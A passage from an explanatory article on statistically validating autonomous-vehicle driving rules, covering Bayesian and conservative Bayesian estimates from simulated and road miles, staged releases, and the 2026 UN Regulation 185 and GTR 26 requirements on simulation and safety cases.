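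The limit also depends on knowing the largest possible harm. If harms ten times as large are only five times as rare, each class of harm adds twice as much to the average as the class below it. Most of the average then comes from the largest harms, which the runs are least likely to contain. Designers can cap the probability of these harms separately, so that a rule cannot pass by preventing many scratched bumpers while causing an extra death.

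### Adding real miles to the simulated estimate

Bayes' rule can combine a simulation with miles driven on real roads. A convenient version treats the earlier evidence as if it were *a* events in *b* miles. After *k* more events in *m* real miles, the expected rate is

(a + k) / (b + m).

Suppose a simulation predicts one serious collision per 100 million miles. The designers doubt the simulator, so they let the result count only as one event in 10 million miles. The cars then drive 50 million miles without a serious collision. The expected rate is now

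(1 + 0) / (10 million + 50 million) = one per 60 million miles.

With one collision in those 50 million miles, it would be one per 30 million.

The expected rate depends heavily on the discount. If the designers had counted the simulation as one event in 100 million miles, the same clean record would have given an expected rate of one event per 150 million miles. The clean record is only weak evidence about which discount was right, because it would have had a 67 per cent chance of occurring under this more optimistic assumption and a 17 per cent chance under the more cautious one.

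The formula also assumes more than the designers may believe. It represents "one event in 10 million miles" as an exponential distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible collision rate. For example, it gives a 9.5 per cent chance that the rate is no higher than one per 100 million miles. The exponential shape makes the arithmetic easy, but the designers may have no evidence for it.

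*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, by Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues (2019), takes a more cautious approach called conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution that fits those beliefs.

In a simple case, the assessor has a confidence θ that the rate is no higher than a goal *g*, and wants to know whether it is below a less strict limit *L*. The least favourable distribution puts probability θ exactly at *g* and all the rest just above *L*. After *m* miles without an event, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

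θe^(−gm) / ( θe^(−gm) + (1 − θ)e^(−Lm) ).

The table applies both methods to the example, with a goal of one per 100 million miles and a limit of one per 20 million. The conservative calculation uses only the 9.5 per cent from the exponential distribution.

| Event-free miles | Confidence with the exponential distribution | Lowest confidence with the conservative method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 9.5% |
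| 50 million | 95% | 44% |
| 100 million | 99.6% | 85% |
| 130 million | 99.9% | 95% |

The methods differ in where they put the other 90.5 per cent of the probability. The exponential distribution puts much of it at rates far above the limit, and a clean record soon makes those rates implausible. The conservative method puts all of it just above the limit, and a clean record takes much longer to make rates that close to it implausible.

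The conservative distribution is not realistic either, since nobody believes that the rate must be one of two exact values, and using it could delay a rule that would save lives. But it gives a minimum level of confidence, and if that minimum is high enough, nobody needs to argue about the shape of the distribution. Good simulation evidence can reduce the miles needed by raising θ. If the assessor could defend a θ of 90 per cent, about 19 million clean miles would give 95 per cent confidence, compared with 60 million by the rule of three.

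Both calculations count only miles driven under the rule in question.

### Releasing the rule in stages

Designers can release a rule to a few vehicles first, monitor them, and withdraw it if failures are more common than predicted. If they withdraw it because of the first failure, the expected number of failures is

1 + (failure rate × miles driven between the first failure and the withdrawal).

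Suppose the true rate is one failure per million miles, ten times the simulated rate, and withdrawing the rule takes a month after the first failure. Counting that first failure, a full fleet driving 10 million miles a month would have about 11 failures before the rule was withdrawn, while a pilot fleet driving 100,000 miles a month would have about 1.1.

The pilot fleet would take ten months on average to have its first failure, so a three-month pilot would miss the problem 74 per cent of the time. The designers therefore need to plan how many miles each stage must cover. If a stage of *m* miles has no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/m per mile. A next stage three times as long should then bring no more than about nine failures, even if nobody withdraws the rule.

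Staged release also depends on being able to withdraw the rule quickly. Tesla could disable the rolling stop with a software update, but the corrected TCAS reversal rule did not enter service until about a decade after the collision near Überlingen.

A staged release offers little protection against an event that is catastrophic the first time it happens. If the event happens once per 100 million miles on average, a pilot of one million miles has about a 99 per cent chance of passing without it, and the rule then goes on to full release with a clean record. Monitoring can help if the disaster has warning signs, such as near misses, that appear much more often than the disaster.

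Some dangers appear only at full scale, such as the queue for Waymo's remote assistants during the San Francisco power cut. Attackers may also not target a rule until many vehicles use it.

### What the UN rules ask for

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved two texts on automated driving in June 2026. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member is expected to begin incorporating all or part of such a regulation into national law, or to give notice that it cannot.

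Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that entry into force was expected to take about a month, but the formal notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest it can enter into force is the end of January 2027.

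Besides simulation, track tests and road trials, GTR 26 requires manufacturers to have an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system. They must monitor and report the driving system's performance in service, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data. Manufacturers also need a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

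The manufacturer has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), Japan's representative said that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

The general standard requires the system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. In comments on the draft GTR, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, objected that this standard has no defined baseline and no method for showing that a system meets it. The group supported combining virtual, track and road tests, but found no benchmark for "sufficient" validation. It also considered the requirements for credible simulation too prescriptive because they covered the qualifications of individual staff. A British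 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have manufacturers explain how they apply the human standard and allow different approaches.

The Alliance quotes two provisions from the draft that could prohibit a driving rule regardless of simulation results. One requires the system to comply with traffic rules, which would prohibit rolling stops wherever the law requires a full stop. The other requires the car to stay where it is after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move, which would prohibit Cruise's practice of pulling over. The Alliance objects that such agents may not arrive quickly everywhere.

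The Alliance also criticises the thresholds for reporting incidents. An injury counts if it needs "medical attention", which could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. An incident also counts if a car needs towing, although minor sensor damage can immobilise it. If the threshold includes many trivial events, a change in the number of reports may be a poor indicator of serious harm.

Some details of how authorities should treat simulations were still under discussion in 2026. A June proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Authorities can run their own tests to check the manufacturer's evidence, and a European Commission proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would let them run these tests as simulations, within the limits of the tools. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the engineering body SAE proposed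 that the authorities' tests should verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's tests, except for road tests that cannot be repeated exactly.

Guidance on interpreting both texts could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

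The European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles give simulation a defined role. They include criteria for assessing results from virtual tools and specify which data manufacturers must report from vehicles in use.

### Primary evidence or only support?

Some engineers want simulation to supply most of the evidence. Claytex's *AVS #6*, an article by a simulation company with a commercial interest in the question, argues that nobody can test every scenario on roads or test tracks. On its reading, a draft of the European rules relies on simulation for most testing and uses physical tests partly to collect data for checking the simulator. Simulation can also supply collision rates, and the international specification ISO/TS 5083 includes calculating such rates as an example of how to validate a system, according to the contents listed in iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles —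 Safety for automated driving systems*.

Others give simulation a supporting role. A statement of French views published by the research institute IRT SystemX (2020) calls for auditors to examine the manufacturer's simulations along with its other safety methods, and for the system's performance to be tested on closed sites and public roads. These physical tests protect against simulator errors that its makers have not noticed.

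Physical tests of a practical length can't measure very rare failures. A regulator that does not accept simulation as evidence about them has to find other evidence before release or rely on monitoring afterwards. Monitoring is reasonable for a rule that might increase the number of minor collisions, because the operator can withdraw the rule after the first few. For a rule that might cause a disaster, the regulator needs convincing evidence before release, such as a proof that the rule cannot cause one or a physical limit on the damage.
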